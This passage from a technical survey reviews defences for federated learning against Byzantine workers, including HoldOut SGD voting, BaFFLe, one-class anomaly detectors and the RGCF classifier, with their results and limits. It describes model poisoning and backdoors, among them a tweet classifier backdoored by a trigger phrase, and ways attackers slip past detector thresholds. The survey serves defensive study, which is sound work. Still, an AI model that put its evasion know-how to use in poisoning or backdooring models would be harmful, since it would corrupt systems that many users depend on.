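In the electrocardiogram tests, the trial sample was 100 recordings from a public dataset rather than from the participating hospitals. Bant scored 0.95 or close to it under every attack in the main comparison, including one in which four of the five hospitals were malicious. A server may therefore be able to use outside data when a good public dataset exists for a similar task.

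In *FL-OA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the root dataset to a third-party auditor. The server forwards all the updates to the auditor, which trains on its own data and scores each update by cosine similarity, much as FLTrust does. The auditor compares only the 30% of coordinates that are largest or most unlike those of other devices. It returns the scores and rescaled updates, and the server computes the weighted average.

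The FL-OA experiments used 100 devices, a fifth of which took part in each round. On CIFAR-10 with i.i.d. data, FL-OA's accuracy was 86% without an attack and 67% when 70% of the devices reversed the signs of half their coordinates. Plain averaging fell to 20% under the same attack. With very unevenly divided data, FL-OA still reached 61%, although the auditor's dataset may then hold fewer than 400 images, about four-fifths of them from one class.

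Much of this robustness comes from changes to the devices' own training, which make honest updates more alike. In one test on CIFAR-100 in which half the devices sent random noise, accuracy was 43% with the full method and 33% without these changes. Comparing all the coordinates instead of 30% of them lowered accuracy by only slightly more than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues caution that accuracy alone is not enough to compare FL-OA directly with other defences, because FL-OA also trains a better model when nobody attacks.

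With this arrangement, the server doesn't need to collect data, but the devices must trust a second organisation to receive every update and audit it honestly. HoldOut SGD avoids a central dataset by having workers vote using their private data. Gauntlet applies loss scoring to a language model, for which public text is plentiful.

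## HoldOut SGD: workers vote using their private data

Zeno's test needs data that the server in federated learning often lacks. *HoldOut SGD* (Azulay, Globerson and colleagues, 2020) therefore has the workers do the testing. In each round, some workers propose gradients and others vote on them after testing each one on their own examples.

### How a round works

1. **Proposals.** The server picks P workers at random. Each computes a gradient on a mini-batch of its own data and sends it in.
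2. **Committee.** The server picks V workers at random as voters and sends each of them all P proposals.
3. **Ranking.** Each voter applies every proposal separately to a copy of the current model and measures the loss on m of its own examples. It votes for the (1 − ε)P proposals that give the lowest loss.
4. **Count.** The server accepts every proposal with at least (1 − ε)V votes, averages the accepted ones and updates the model.

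The server draws both groups afresh each round, so Byzantine workers can't prepare messages for particular voters.

With 12 proposers, 12 voters and ε = 1/3, each voter casts eight votes and a proposal needs eight to pass. At least one proposal always passes, because the voters cast 12 × 8 = 96 votes in total, and if every proposal had seven or fewer, the total would be at most 84. In general, V voters cast (1 − ε)PV votes on P proposals, so the proposals can't all receive fewer than the (1 − ε)V votes needed to pass.

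This guarantees an update, but whether the update is good depends on the honest voters. If four of the 12 voters are Byzantine and all back a false proposal, the proposal still needs four of the eight honest votes. Suppose each honest voter, misled by the noise in its own sample, has an 8% chance of voting for that proposal, independently of the others. The chance that four or more do so is only 0.2%. With Zeno's single sample, one unlucky draw can let in every false message. But voting helps little when individual voters are unreliable. If each has a 40% chance of error, the false proposal passes 41% of the time.

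The threshold also produces false positives. An honest proposal that gets no votes from Byzantine workers needs votes from all eight honest workers, so one mistaken honest worker is enough to discard it.

### The theorem and its error floor

Azulay and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for any Byzantine fraction below one half. It rests on three main assumptions:

- The average loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount α in every direction and so has a single minimum. Neural networks don't satisfy this.
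- The workers' data are i.i.d.
- Honest workers form a majority of both the proposers and the voters in every round.

The theorem also limits the length of the gradient on any example to G, and the rate at which the gradient changes to β. After T rounds, the expected loss is then above its minimum by at most about

G²/(2α√m) + (βG²/4α²) · (log T)/T.

The second term vanishes as training continues. The first is an error floor that remains, though quadrupling the number of examples m in each voter's sample halves it. The floor arises because a voter judges proposals by their loss on this sample, where the gradient differs from the true one by up to about G/√m. A proposal can therefore lower the loss on the sample without lowering the true loss.

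The same assumptions imply that the loss is never more than G²/(2α) above its minimum, even before training. The floor is therefore 1/√m of that maximum, or 10% with 100 examples per voter and about 3% with 1,000. Adding voters doesn't lower the floor, because the proof relies on only one honest voter's judgement for each accepted proposal.

### How large the committee has to be

Random selection sometimes produces a committee with a Byzantine majority. To keep the chance of this below δ over the whole of training, the theorem requires both P and V to be at least

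2(1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)² · ln(2T/δ).

For ε = 0.33, 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the first factor is 28.7 and the logarithm is 12.2, which gives 351. The Byzantine fraction affects this figure much more than the number of rounds does; 10,000 rounds would raise it only to 417.

| Byzantine fraction | Proposers and voters required, each |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 46 |
| 0.20 | 95 |
| 0.33 | 351 |
| 0.40 | 1,099 |
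| 0.45 | 4,639 |

The formula is cautious. Calculating the probabilities directly for a very large pool of workers gives about 160 instead of 351.

The experiments used far smaller groups, with 30 proposers and 30 voters on MNIST and 12 of each on CIFAR-10, drawn from 100 workers. If 33 of the 100 are Byzantine, a committee of 30 has a Byzantine majority in about 0.5% of rounds and a committee of 12 in about 5%. The CIFAR-10 run lasted 1,000 rounds, so about 50 of its committees probably had a Byzantine majority. In a committee of 12, Byzantine voters need eight votes to pass any proposal they like, and they have that many in about 1% of rounds. With seven, they still need one honest vote.

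The proposers are a more serious problem. The proof assumes that any proposal an honest voter backs does at least as well on that voter's data as some honest proposal. An honest majority of proposers doesn't guarantee this. If only seven of 12 proposers are honest, a voter with eight votes must give at least one to a false proposal, however bad it is. If the honest voters agree on which false proposal is the least bad, it passes. With 12 proposers drawn from the same 100 workers, five or more are Byzantine in about 35% of rounds. Larger groups don't solve this, because the number of Byzantine proposers still exceeds its average in a large share of rounds.

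A simple remedy is to run the method as if ε were one half. Each voter then votes for only half the proposals, and a proposal needs half the votes. If most proposers and most voters are honest, every accepted proposal has at least one honest vote and did at least as well on that voter's data as some honest proposal. However, the server also discards more honest gradients.

Even then, the proof makes the same mistake as Zeno's. It treats the honest proposal used for comparison as independent of the voter's data, but that proposal is determined by the voter's ranking, which is based on the data. The theorem is therefore best read as a guide to how the error depends on m and T.

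### Results under a small coordinated shift

For MNIST, Azulay and colleagues gave each worker 2,000 examples and trained a network with one hidden layer for 100 rounds. For CIFAR-10, each worker had 1,000 examples, and the model was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. A third of the workers were Byzantine in both cases.

The attack was a stronger form of the small coordinated shift from *A Little Is Enough*. The attacker knew the honest gradients and ran the server's rule in advance, increasing the shift until the rule would no longer select it. The attack on each defence therefore used roughly the largest shift in that direction that the defence would accept. Byzantine voters voted for all the Byzantine proposals and cast their remaining votes at random.

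| Rule | Accuracy lost on MNIST | Accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| HoldOut SGD | little or none | about 15% |
| Trimmed mean | 4% | 50% |
| Krum | over 50% | over 65% |

The drops in accuracy on CIFAR-10 are probably relative, since LeNet-5 is not accurate enough on this dataset to lose 65 percentage points. Without an attack, HoldOut SGD learned MNIST as fast as plain averaging.

These results are good evidence that a loss test can catch a shift that distance-based rules miss, even with committees much smaller than the theorem requires. They don't show whether voting works better than a single test by the server, because the comparison leaves out Zeno. The attacker varied only the size of the shift. An attacker that also chose its direction could look for a shift that barely affects the voters' losses in one round but harms the model over many.

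Voting can even work without an honest majority if the server keeps several models. In *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024), the server picks one model from a short list and one worker to train it, then adds the trained model to the list. Every worker votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own data, and the server deletes the model with the fewest votes. If 40% of the workers are honest, a list of two is long enough to keep a model that honest workers voted for. At the end, each worker chooses a model from the list.

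With 35 workers, 60% of them Byzantine, LiD-FL reached 72% accuracy on a set of handwritten characters under the small shift, while the four other rules tested reached at most 5%. But only one worker trains in each round, which wastes most of the computing power. The theorem again assumes strong convexity and i.i.d. data.

### Running it without a server

Azulay and colleagues also describe a version without a server. Proposers and voters broadcast their messages to everyone, and each worker counts the votes and updates its own copy of the model. Someone still has to choose the committees, and Byzantine voters can send different votes to different workers, whose models would then drift apart.

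The solutions come from *Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016), a design for a shared ledger of payments. In each round, a worker signs the round number with its secret key, then hashes the signature together with a random string that all workers share. If the resulting number is below a set limit, the worker is a proposer. It repeats the draw for the role of voter. Nobody else can predict the result, but anyone can check it once the worker publishes its signature. An attacker therefore can't identify the voters and knock them offline before they vote.

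A third random committee then runs Algorand's agreement procedure, so all honest workers continue with the same parameters. This procedure works only if more than two-thirds of its participants are honest, which lowers the tolerable Byzantine fraction from under one half to under one third. Azulay and colleagues leave a full evaluation of this version to future work.

In both versions, nobody else can check a vote, because it depends on data that only the voter has. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) makes this objection to two later schemes that also vote on private data. Its committees instead judge a proposal by its size in each layer of the network and its direction compared with other updates, and they publish these figures with the vote. Other workers can recompute the figures and expose a dishonest voter, but the committees do not test the loss directly.

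### Communication and privacy

Azulay and colleagues estimate on the order of P + V messages per round with a server, and n(P + V) without one, plus the messages needed for agreement. This understates the traffic, because every voter must receive all P proposals. A gradient for a million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 4 megabytes. Sending 12 proposals to each of 12 voters therefore takes 576 megabytes per round, and sending 351 proposals to each of 351 voters takes about 490 gigabytes. Voters also do more computation than proposers. Testing 12 proposals on 1,000 examples means running the network 12,000 times, while a proposer in the CIFAR-10 test computed a gradient on 256 examples.

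Gradients can reveal some of the private data used to compute them. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can reconstruct training examples by searching for artificial ones that produce the same gradient. It reports that this works poorly with large batches, high-resolution images or several local steps. HoldOut SGD uses fairly large batches, but its workers take only one local step. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that attacks now work on large batches and exploit information that leaks over many rounds.

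In ordinary federated learning, only the server sees individual gradients. With HoldOut SGD, the voters, including any Byzantine ones, see them too. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each worker would have been a voter about 120 times and received about 1,440 gradients in total. The method also can't be used with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the gradients, because voters have to test each proposal separately.

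### Why a loss test misses backdoors

Azulay and colleagues exclude backdoors from their claims. A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs with the attacker's trigger. In a standard example, the model labels cars in front of a striped background as birds. The attacker trains on a mixture of genuine images and mislabelled images of these cars, so the update can lower the loss on ordinary images as much as an honest update does. Voters with no such cars in their private data then have no basis for rejecting it.

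A few such examples would hardly help. If one of a voter's 1,000 images shows a striped car, and the backdoor raises the loss on that image by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.005. A larger sample doesn't change this unless it contains a greater share of triggering inputs, and the attacker can choose a feature that is rare or absent in ordinary data. Zeno, Bant and every other test of average loss have the same weakness. For the same reason, high test accuracy isn't evidence that a defence stops backdoors. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) measures ordinary accuracy and the backdoor's success rate separately.

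Workers' private data can still help if the voters look at more than the average loss. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has ten randomly chosen workers check the combined model after each round. Each worker measures how the error rate for every class has changed since the previous model and compares this with the changes between earlier accepted models. A backdoor often changes the error rates for one or two classes, even when overall accuracy stays the same. If five or more workers object, the server discards the whole round. The voters see only the combined model, so the method works with secure aggregation but can't identify the worker responsible.

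On CIFAR-10, with a history of 20 models, the voters caught every striped-car backdoor and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. Testing on the server's own data also caught every backdoor, but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. When attackers adjusted their updates to pass the test on their own data, at most 11% got past the voters. Andreina and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the workers' data, which an attacker can't see and so can't fully prepare for.

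That variety also makes honest voters disagree. Up to half of them misjudged some of the adjusted backdoors, so by the paper's calculation the vote can tolerate only three malicious voters out of ten. The method also needs a long enough history of models. On a dataset of handwritten characters, it caught every attack with 20 models but none with ten, even though the backdoor mislabelled an entire class and so should have been easy to see in ordinary data.

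## One-class detectors trained only on honest updates

A false update can pass a test of average loss and still look unusual in other ways. A one-class detector learns a region that contains known honest updates and flags any update outside it. Unlike RGCF, a classifier trained on labelled bad gradients, it needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can catch new ones. It can also work without an honest majority, because it compares each update with honest updates from outside the current round.

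### Three ways to describe honest examples

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary between the honest examples and the rest of the space. Given N honest examples x₁, …, x_N, it finds the vector w and the number r that minimise

½‖w‖² − r + (1/νN) Σ max(0, r − ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩).

Here φ is a fixed mapping into a space with more dimensions. The boundary is flat in that space but can curve around the examples in the original space. Training places the boundary as far as possible from the origin while keeping most honest examples beyond it. The detector flags x if ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ is less than r. The operator chooses ν, which limits the share of training examples on the origin's side of the boundary. With ν = 0.05, at most 50 of 1,000 honest training examples fall on that side.

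Deep SVDD (Support Vector Data Description) uses a neural network as the mapping φ and a sphere as the boundary. As *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) explains, training adjusts the network so that honest examples fit into a small sphere around a centre c, which is fixed in advance. It minimises

R² + (1/νN) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²),

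usually with a small penalty on the network's weights. The radius R then serves as the threshold. This objective has a useless solution, called hypersphere collapse, in which the network maps every possible input to c. The sphere shrinks to a point and the detector accepts everything.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input x into a short code and then rebuilds an approximation x̃ from the code. Training on honest examples minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̃‖², and the detector flags inputs with a high error. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number in the code, the decoder rebuilds the input from a random draw from these distributions, and an extra term in the objective keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

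Suppose honest updates have two coordinates that are always nearly equal, such as (1.0, 1.1). An autoencoder with a one-number code can store their average, 1.05, and return (1.05, 1.05), a squared error of 0.005. For the false update (1, −1), it stores 0 and returns (0, 0), a squared error of 2. But it reconstructs (50, 50) with no error, although no honest update is that large. A one-class SVM with a suitable mapping would flag (50, 50) because it lies far from all the training examples. Real autoencoders are nonlinear and seldom extrapolate this well, but a low error still shows only that an update fits the learned pattern.

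### An autoencoder for model weights

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, trained a plain autoencoder on 3,000 weights sampled from one layer of an image classifier, using updates the server had collected earlier. The paper does not explain how the server would verify that those updates were honest.

A year later, the same group suggested a better source of honest updates. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), the server trains the same kind of model on a public dataset and saves its weights after every step. These weights are honest because no worker takes part. The experiments used the test sets of the three datasets as the public data. This favours the method, since a real public dataset would probably resemble the workers' data less closely.

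The server randomly samples coordinates from each set of weights, and a VAE compresses the sample into 100 numbers. In each round, the server calculates the reconstruction error of every worker's weights, discards the weights whose error is above the mean, and averages the rest. An attacker can't know this threshold in advance because it depends on all the messages in the round.

Li and colleagues tested the detector with 100 workers per round. Between 20 and 50 of them were malicious and flipped the signs of their weights, added Gaussian noise or planted a backdoor. One backdoor made the model classify any tweet containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive. The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. It combines the share of flagged workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that were flagged.

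| Dataset | Added noise | Flipped signs | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The model also stayed accurate when half the workers flipped signs or added noise. Filters that only compare workers with each other have no guarantee when half are attackers. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate. With 30 attackers among 100 workers, an F1 score of 0.87 means about nine honest workers discarded per round if no attackers are missed, or about seven attackers missed if no honest workers are discarded.

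Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025), in *FL-CLEANER*, point out that a mean threshold wrongly flags almost half the workers when nobody attacks. Li and colleagues report that accuracy hardly suffers in that case. Both can be true because dropping half the workers at random only doubles the noise variance of the average.

A mean threshold can also accept updates from attackers. Suppose 70 honest workers have errors near 1 and 30 Byzantine workers have errors near 5. The mean is 2.2, which separates the two groups. If one Byzantine worker raises its error to 1,000, the mean rises to about 12 and the other 29 Byzantine workers pass.

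Ben Ghali and colleagues look for a gap in the errors instead of using the mean. The server sorts the errors and accepts updates from the lowest upward until the jump to the next error exceeds 30% of the whole range. They tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 workers, 30 of them attackers, and half of the workers took part in each round. The detector blocked every attacker that flipped signs, added noise, enlarged its update or sent a constant value, and it discarded no honest workers. Without an attack, it discarded fewer than 1% of honest workers. However, one extreme message also defeats this rule. In the example, it raises the range to 999, so the server allows a jump of about 300 and accepts the 29 workers with errors near 5.

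### A one-class SVM for heart signals and daily activities

In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) examine a model's behavior on data instead of its weights. Their server uses a detector and needs a trusted public dataset with examples of every class.

1. **Reference.** The server trains a reference model on one part of the public data.
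2. **Features.** It runs the examples through this model. For each one, it records the input, the activations (outputs) of the last convolutional layer, and the probability that the model gives to the correct class.
3. **Detector.** It trains a one-class SVM on these records.
4. **Test.** When a worker sends its parameters, the server loads them into the reference model, runs the other part of the public data and calculates the share of examples that the SVM flags.
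5. **Threshold.** It discards the update if this share is too high. The limit is the share flagged for the honest reference model on the second part of the data, plus the difference between its shares on the two parts.

The features still have many dimensions, but the final decision depends on a single percentage, so the detector can misjudge many individual examples and still classify the update correctly.

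The experiments covered two tasks: classifying heartbeats in electrocardiograms, and recognising 14 activities, such as walking and typing, from motion sensors. One of the three workers was malicious. This worker used four attacks on its training data (random labels, random labels with noisy inputs, swapped labels, and noisy inputs) and four on the model (enlarged weights with flipped signs, one constant value for every weight, added noise, and training that raises the loss). The table shows the percentage of examples that the SVM flagged.

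| Task | Threshold | Honest workers | Attacks on data | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 25 | 9.7–22.1 | 47.7–100 | 96.1–100 |
| Activities | 30 | 10.0–23.5 | 81.2–100 | 90.1–100 |

In these tests, the detector caught all 16 malicious updates and discarded none of the 32 honest ones. The sample is small, however, and one honest worker came within three percentage points of the threshold. The lowest figure for an attack, 47.7%, came from swapping the labels of only two of the five heartbeat classes. An attacker that changed fewer labels would probably come closer to the threshold or fall below it.

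Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the detector misses small changes, which many colluding workers might use to do harm. They also acknowledge that they tested only a small number of workers and no attacks designed against the detector. The public dataset has to stay representative, so the method does not suit tasks in which new classes keep appearing, such as recognising new viruses. They suggest that an active research community could keep the dataset up to date.

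The stated running time is proportional to the number of workers, regardless of model size. This omits the time needed to run every submitted model on the public test data, which is longer for larger models.

### Deep SVDD with a root dataset

In *Mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning through deep one-class classification*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) again use model parameters, but let a network learn which features to extract. The server uses a root dataset to train a Deep SVDD detector on honest model parameters and to set its decision boundary. The detector's objective includes a term based on random noise injection to prevent hypersphere collapse.

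They tested the detector on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against targeted and untargeted attacks, including one adapted to the defence, and compared it with five other robust methods. They report that it remained robust when more than half the workers were Byzantine and the data were very unevenly divided. It also worked with a root dataset similar but not identical to the workers' data.

In the form of Deep SVDD given above, ν limits the share of training examples that fall outside the sphere. It doesn't limit how many of the workers' honest updates fall outside and become false positives, because those updates come from other data.

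### Comparing four outlier detectors

Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared a one-class SVM with three other outlier detectors on MNIST, with a quarter of the workers malicious. The one-class SVM classified 97% of cases correctly. Isolation forest, which separates examples by random splits, reached 88.8%. Local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around an example with the density around its neighbours, reached 87.8%. Robust covariance, which fits an ellipse around the data, reached 81.9%.

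Mapakshi and colleagues used each worker's loss and its per-class precision, recall and F1 score as features, rather than gradients or weights. They scaled each measure to between 0 and 1. In a real system, the server would have to calculate these measures on its own labelled data, because a Byzantine worker could report false ones.

The researchers also knew which workers were honest and which were malicious, and they describe training the detectors on these labels as a "supervised approach". They searched for the best settings for each method. The 97% therefore doesn't show how a one-class SVM would perform if the server had only honest examples and no labelled attacks to help choose its settings.

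Accuracy also does not separate the two kinds of error, discarding honest workers and missing malicious ones. If a quarter of the cases were malicious, a detector that called every worker honest would be 75% accurate. A 3% error rate could then mean that the detector discarded 4% of the honest workers or that it missed 12% of the malicious ones.

Local outlier factor may have done worse because malicious workers that behave alike form a dense cluster, where none of them looks isolated. In the training experiments, Mapakshi and colleagues used only the one-class SVM. It helped greatly when attackers manipulated the weights directly, but made almost no difference when they added artificial images with false labels, an attack that did little harm to most models even without the detector.

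### Honest updates change during training

A detector trained on honest updates from early in training may flag honest updates later, because the gradient usually shrinks as training proceeds and the parameters move away from their starting values. Raza and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because their model reached its best accuracy after a single round.

Li and colleagues account for how weights change during training by training the detector on weights from every step of the central run. This widens the region the detector accepts, so a worker that sends weights from a much earlier stage might pass, since those weights were once honest. *FedCAM*, by Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, describes a related method, FedCVAE, that gives the autoencoder the round number as an additional input.

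Another solution is to measure each worker relative to the current round. Ben Ghali and colleagues subtract the geometric median of all the workers' activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. They report that the activations drift during training, but their deviations from the median keep a stable distribution. To collect honest examples, the server trains a copy of the model on only 250 images and saves the activations from epochs 11 to 20. It ignores the first ten epochs because the activations still vary widely. But the median comes from the workers, so this method again depends on an honest majority.

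The server can also retrain the detector in every round, as in *FLAD* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It trains a separate copy of the current model on each batch of a small clean dataset to produce fresh honest updates. For each selected layer, it then trains a small network to output 1 for all of these updates. The spread of the outputs determines how close workers' features must be to count as one cluster, and the server keeps the cluster that best matches its own updates. For MNIST, the clean dataset has 300 images in batches of 64, so each network has only about five honest updates to learn from. A network that outputs 1 for every input also satisfies the objective perfectly, a trivial solution much like hypersphere collapse.

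*FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) needs no dataset. The server feeds random noise into each worker's model and records the activations in every layer. An autoencoder, updated each round from the current shared model, measures how unusual those activations are, and the mean and spread of its errors across workers determine the threshold. The detector therefore keeps up with changes in the model during training, but a false update that gets through also alters the shared model used to update the autoencoder in the next round. The method also assumes that most workers are honest.

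### What the reduction leaves out

A detector can flag an update only if the update differs in the features the server keeps. If the server samples 3,000 of a million weights, a change confined to 100 weights has a 74% chance of missing the sample entirely. Bellafqira and colleagues argue that detectors based on sampled weights have trouble detecting backdoors and other attacks that change the parameters only slightly. Li and colleagues accept that compressing updates causes some distortion, but say that honest and malicious updates remain clearly separate after compression. Their plots support this for the attacks shown, which flip signs or add noise. They leave the search for a better compression method to future work.

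FLAD has a similar gap on large models. The first layer of its feature network has a tenth as many units as inputs, so examining a model layer with a million parameters would require 100 billion weights in that first layer alone. For CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues therefore examine only three layers of ResNet-18, which hold less than half a percent of its roughly 11 million parameters. A false message that differs from an honest one only in the other layers would have the same features as the honest one. The paper's adaptive attack instead searches for changes that mislead the feature networks.

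Activations depend on all the earlier layers, so they avoid this gap. Hallaji and colleagues show that a small change Δ in the parameters changes the activations by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each activation depends on each parameter. The test therefore gives more weight to changes that affect the model's behaviour, but it measures behaviour only on the inputs that the server tries. If the server records 1,000 numbers from a model with a million parameters, at least 999,000 independent directions leave those numbers unchanged to first order, and some of them may change the model's behaviour on other inputs.

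Activations can reveal backdoors that a loss test misses. Ben Ghali and colleagues' detector cut one backdoor's success rate on MNIST from 95.4% to 0.2%, and another's on Fashion-MNIST from 100% to 0.3%. The server measured activations on 500 images without the attacker's trigger, so training on the backdoor must also have changed how the model processed normal inputs. Both attacks were previously published, and neither was designed to keep those activations unchanged.

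Autoencoders still have trouble detecting the small coordinated shift if honest noise has no pattern. In the running example with a million parameters and σ = 1, the noise in a sample of 3,000 coordinates has a squared length of about 3,000. If the noise is independent across coordinates, a code of 100 numbers can capture only about a thirtieth of it, which leaves an honest reconstruction error of about 2,900. A noiseless false message with a shift of length 1,000, or 1 in each coordinate, has almost the same error, so the autoencoder works like a distance filter. But if 99% of the honest noise lay in directions that the code can represent, the honest error would be about 30, while the false one would usually still be near 2,900.

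Neither Li and colleagues nor Raza and colleagues tested this shift. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker must either make large changes, which the detector catches, or small ones, which averaging makes harmless. They support this with a formula for a single step of linear regression, in which the expected damage is proportional to the attackers' share of the total weight and grows with the size of the change. The formula does not cover training over many steps, where small changes in the same direction add up.

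## RGCF: a classifier trained on simulated faults

A server with clean data can also simulate faulty updates and train a detector on these and correct ones. Chirra, Nadimpalli and Rao (2023) did this with a small neural network in *A Robust Classification Framework for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They call their method RGCF (Robust Gradient Classification Framework) and describe it as robust to any number of Byzantine workers.

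### How the filter works

At each step, the server picks one worker at random, sends it the current parameters and receives one gradient. The filter takes the gradient's d coordinates and the current loss as inputs, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and outputs 1 for Byzantine or 0 for honest. If the output is 0, the server updates the model with this gradient alone. Otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged. The loss is included because honest gradients change during training, and the loss roughly indicates how far training has progressed.

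To train the filter, the server simulates a training run on 10,000 clean MNIST images with two workers, one sending honest gradients and the other sending Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. At each of 500 steps, the server picks one of the two workers at random, runs the filter on its message, and adjusts the filter's weights to reduce its classification error. The server updates the simulated model with only the honest gradients, regardless of the filter's output, because an untrained filter could disrupt the run.

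The filter's loss function counts errors on Byzantine gradients ten times as heavily as errors on honest ones. This has the same effect as simulating ten Byzantine workers for every honest one. With equal numbers of Byzantine and honest gradients, an ideal filter would reject any gradient with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being Byzantine. It would miss fewer Byzantine gradients than a filter trained with equal weights, but discard more honest ones.

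### Judging one message at a time

RGCF learns what is normal from the simulation instead of from the other workers' messages, so it doesn't need the honest majority that Krum and the median require. The server also doesn't need an estimate of ε.

However, if the filter accepts, say, 95% of honest gradients and 1% of false ones, the share of false gradients among those the server accepts depends on ε.

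| Byzantine workers | False gradients among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 51% |

A filter therefore needs a false-negative rate of almost zero to be robust to any number of Byzantine workers. If every worker is Byzantine, even a perfect filter can only keep the model from getting worse.

Using one gradient per update also loses the noise reduction that comes from averaging. In the running example, the noise vector in each update is about seven times as long as the one in the average of 50 honest gradients.

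### Tests with up to 100% Byzantine workers

Chirra and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network from scratch on another 50,000 MNIST images. They mention five attacks but list four:

- a scaled vector of Gaussian noise,
- the true gradient, reversed and scaled,
- a vector with 1 in every coordinate, and
- the true gradient plus Gaussian noise multiplied by 50.

The main results show only whether training converged. Training with RGCF converged against every attack, whether 20%, 33%, 50% or 90% of the workers were Byzantine. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean also converged against every attack at 20% and 33%. Bulyan did too at 20%, the only setting in which its conditions held.

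At 50%, Krum still worked against random and shifted gradients but failed against reversed gradients and all-ones vectors. The trimmed mean failed against all four attacks. The median failed against at least three, and the paper's text and table give conflicting results for random gradients. At 90%, only RGCF converged, and against reversed gradients it performed almost as well as a perfect filter, which accepts every honest message and no false ones.

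In the test with 100% Byzantine workers, every worker sent reversed gradients. RGCF rejected them all, so the model kept its initial parameters. Chirra and colleagues show this result only for reversed gradients.

They also report that RGCF is about ten times as fast as the other methods. With ten workers, an update took 0.063 seconds with RGCF, between 0.51 and 0.52 with Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and about 43 with Bulyan. (The paper gives no unit, but seconds seem likely.) Most of RGCF's advantage comes from collecting one gradient instead of ten. The similar times for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean suggest that collecting the gradients took far longer than filtering them, and that the simulated workers ran one after another. Real workers would compute at the same time, which would remove much of the difference. When 90% of the workers are Byzantine, RGCF also needs about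 ten messages for every one it can use.

### What the filter may have learned

Chirra and colleagues write that the filter classifies gradients by direction alone, and that training on random noise generalises to a wide range of attacks. The test results also fit a simpler explanation, that the filter measures length. The paper describes no step that rescales gradients to a common length. In a network of 60,000 parameters, the simulated noise has a length of about 245. That is seven times the length of the noise used to test FABA in 2019, which was already easy to spot. A vector of ones is as long as the simulated noise, and the shifted gradients are about 50 times longer.

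The reversed gradients were probably long as well, although Chirra and colleagues don't state their scale. If half the workers had sent reversed gradients of normal length, these would have roughly cancelled the other half's gradients under the trimmed mean, and training would have stalled. Instead, the loss rose so fast that Chirra and colleagues left the trimmed mean out of the graph.

Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both use a flat boundary to separate honest gradients from noise, could not classify the gradients accurately. That is also what we would expect if length were the main difference. Noise surrounds the short honest gradients, so any flat boundary with the honest gradients on one side leaves about half of the noise there too.

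Recognising the right direction would be much harder, because very different model parameters can give the same loss. Swapping two hidden units in a network leaves its output and loss unchanged but swaps the corresponding coordinates of the gradient. A new training run with a different random start can therefore have the same loss as the simulated run but a completely different gradient. The filter was trained on only one simulated run, with about 250 honest gradients. Rescaling all messages to the same length before testing would show whether it had learned anything about direction.

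All four attacks are crude, and Chirra and colleagues did not test the small coordinated shift. A filter that relies on length would probably miss it, as distance filters do. The server could add such shifts to the simulation, but the attacker could then choose a different direction.

The filter also grows with the model. Its first layer has 64 weights for every model parameter. Chirra and colleagues cite GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, as an example of why distributed training matters. A filter for GPT-3 would need about 11 trillion weights in its first layer.

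The filter's second input, the loss on the worker's own mini-batch, is another weakness. The server doesn't have this loss, so the worker would have to report it, and a Byzantine worker could report whatever value makes its gradient look normal. This weakness is easier to fix, because the server could instead calculate the loss on its own clean images.

### The missing baseline

Chirra and colleagues do not report the network's accuracy when trained only on the 10,000 clean images. MNIST is easy enough that a small convolutional network usually classifies well over 95% of test digits correctly with that many training images. The workers' 50,000 images can then add only a few percentage points, and the server could avoid Byzantine workers entirely by training on the clean images alone.

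The comparison matters for every method that needs clean data. Zeno++ passed it on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work used far more clean data than the 50 images they used. With so few images, a good result has to come mainly from the workers. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026), the server uses its small clean dataset both for training and for filtering the workers' updates by angle or loss.

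RGCF makes more sense in the application that Chirra and colleagues propose, a language model that completes text on phones and laptops. A small control group of trusted devices would supply enough clean data to train the filter, but not enough to train the language model. Chirra and colleagues did not test this application, which would require a very large filter. The approach also assumes that the trusted users write like everyone else, because the filter learns what is normal from their data.

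### Attacks outside the simulation

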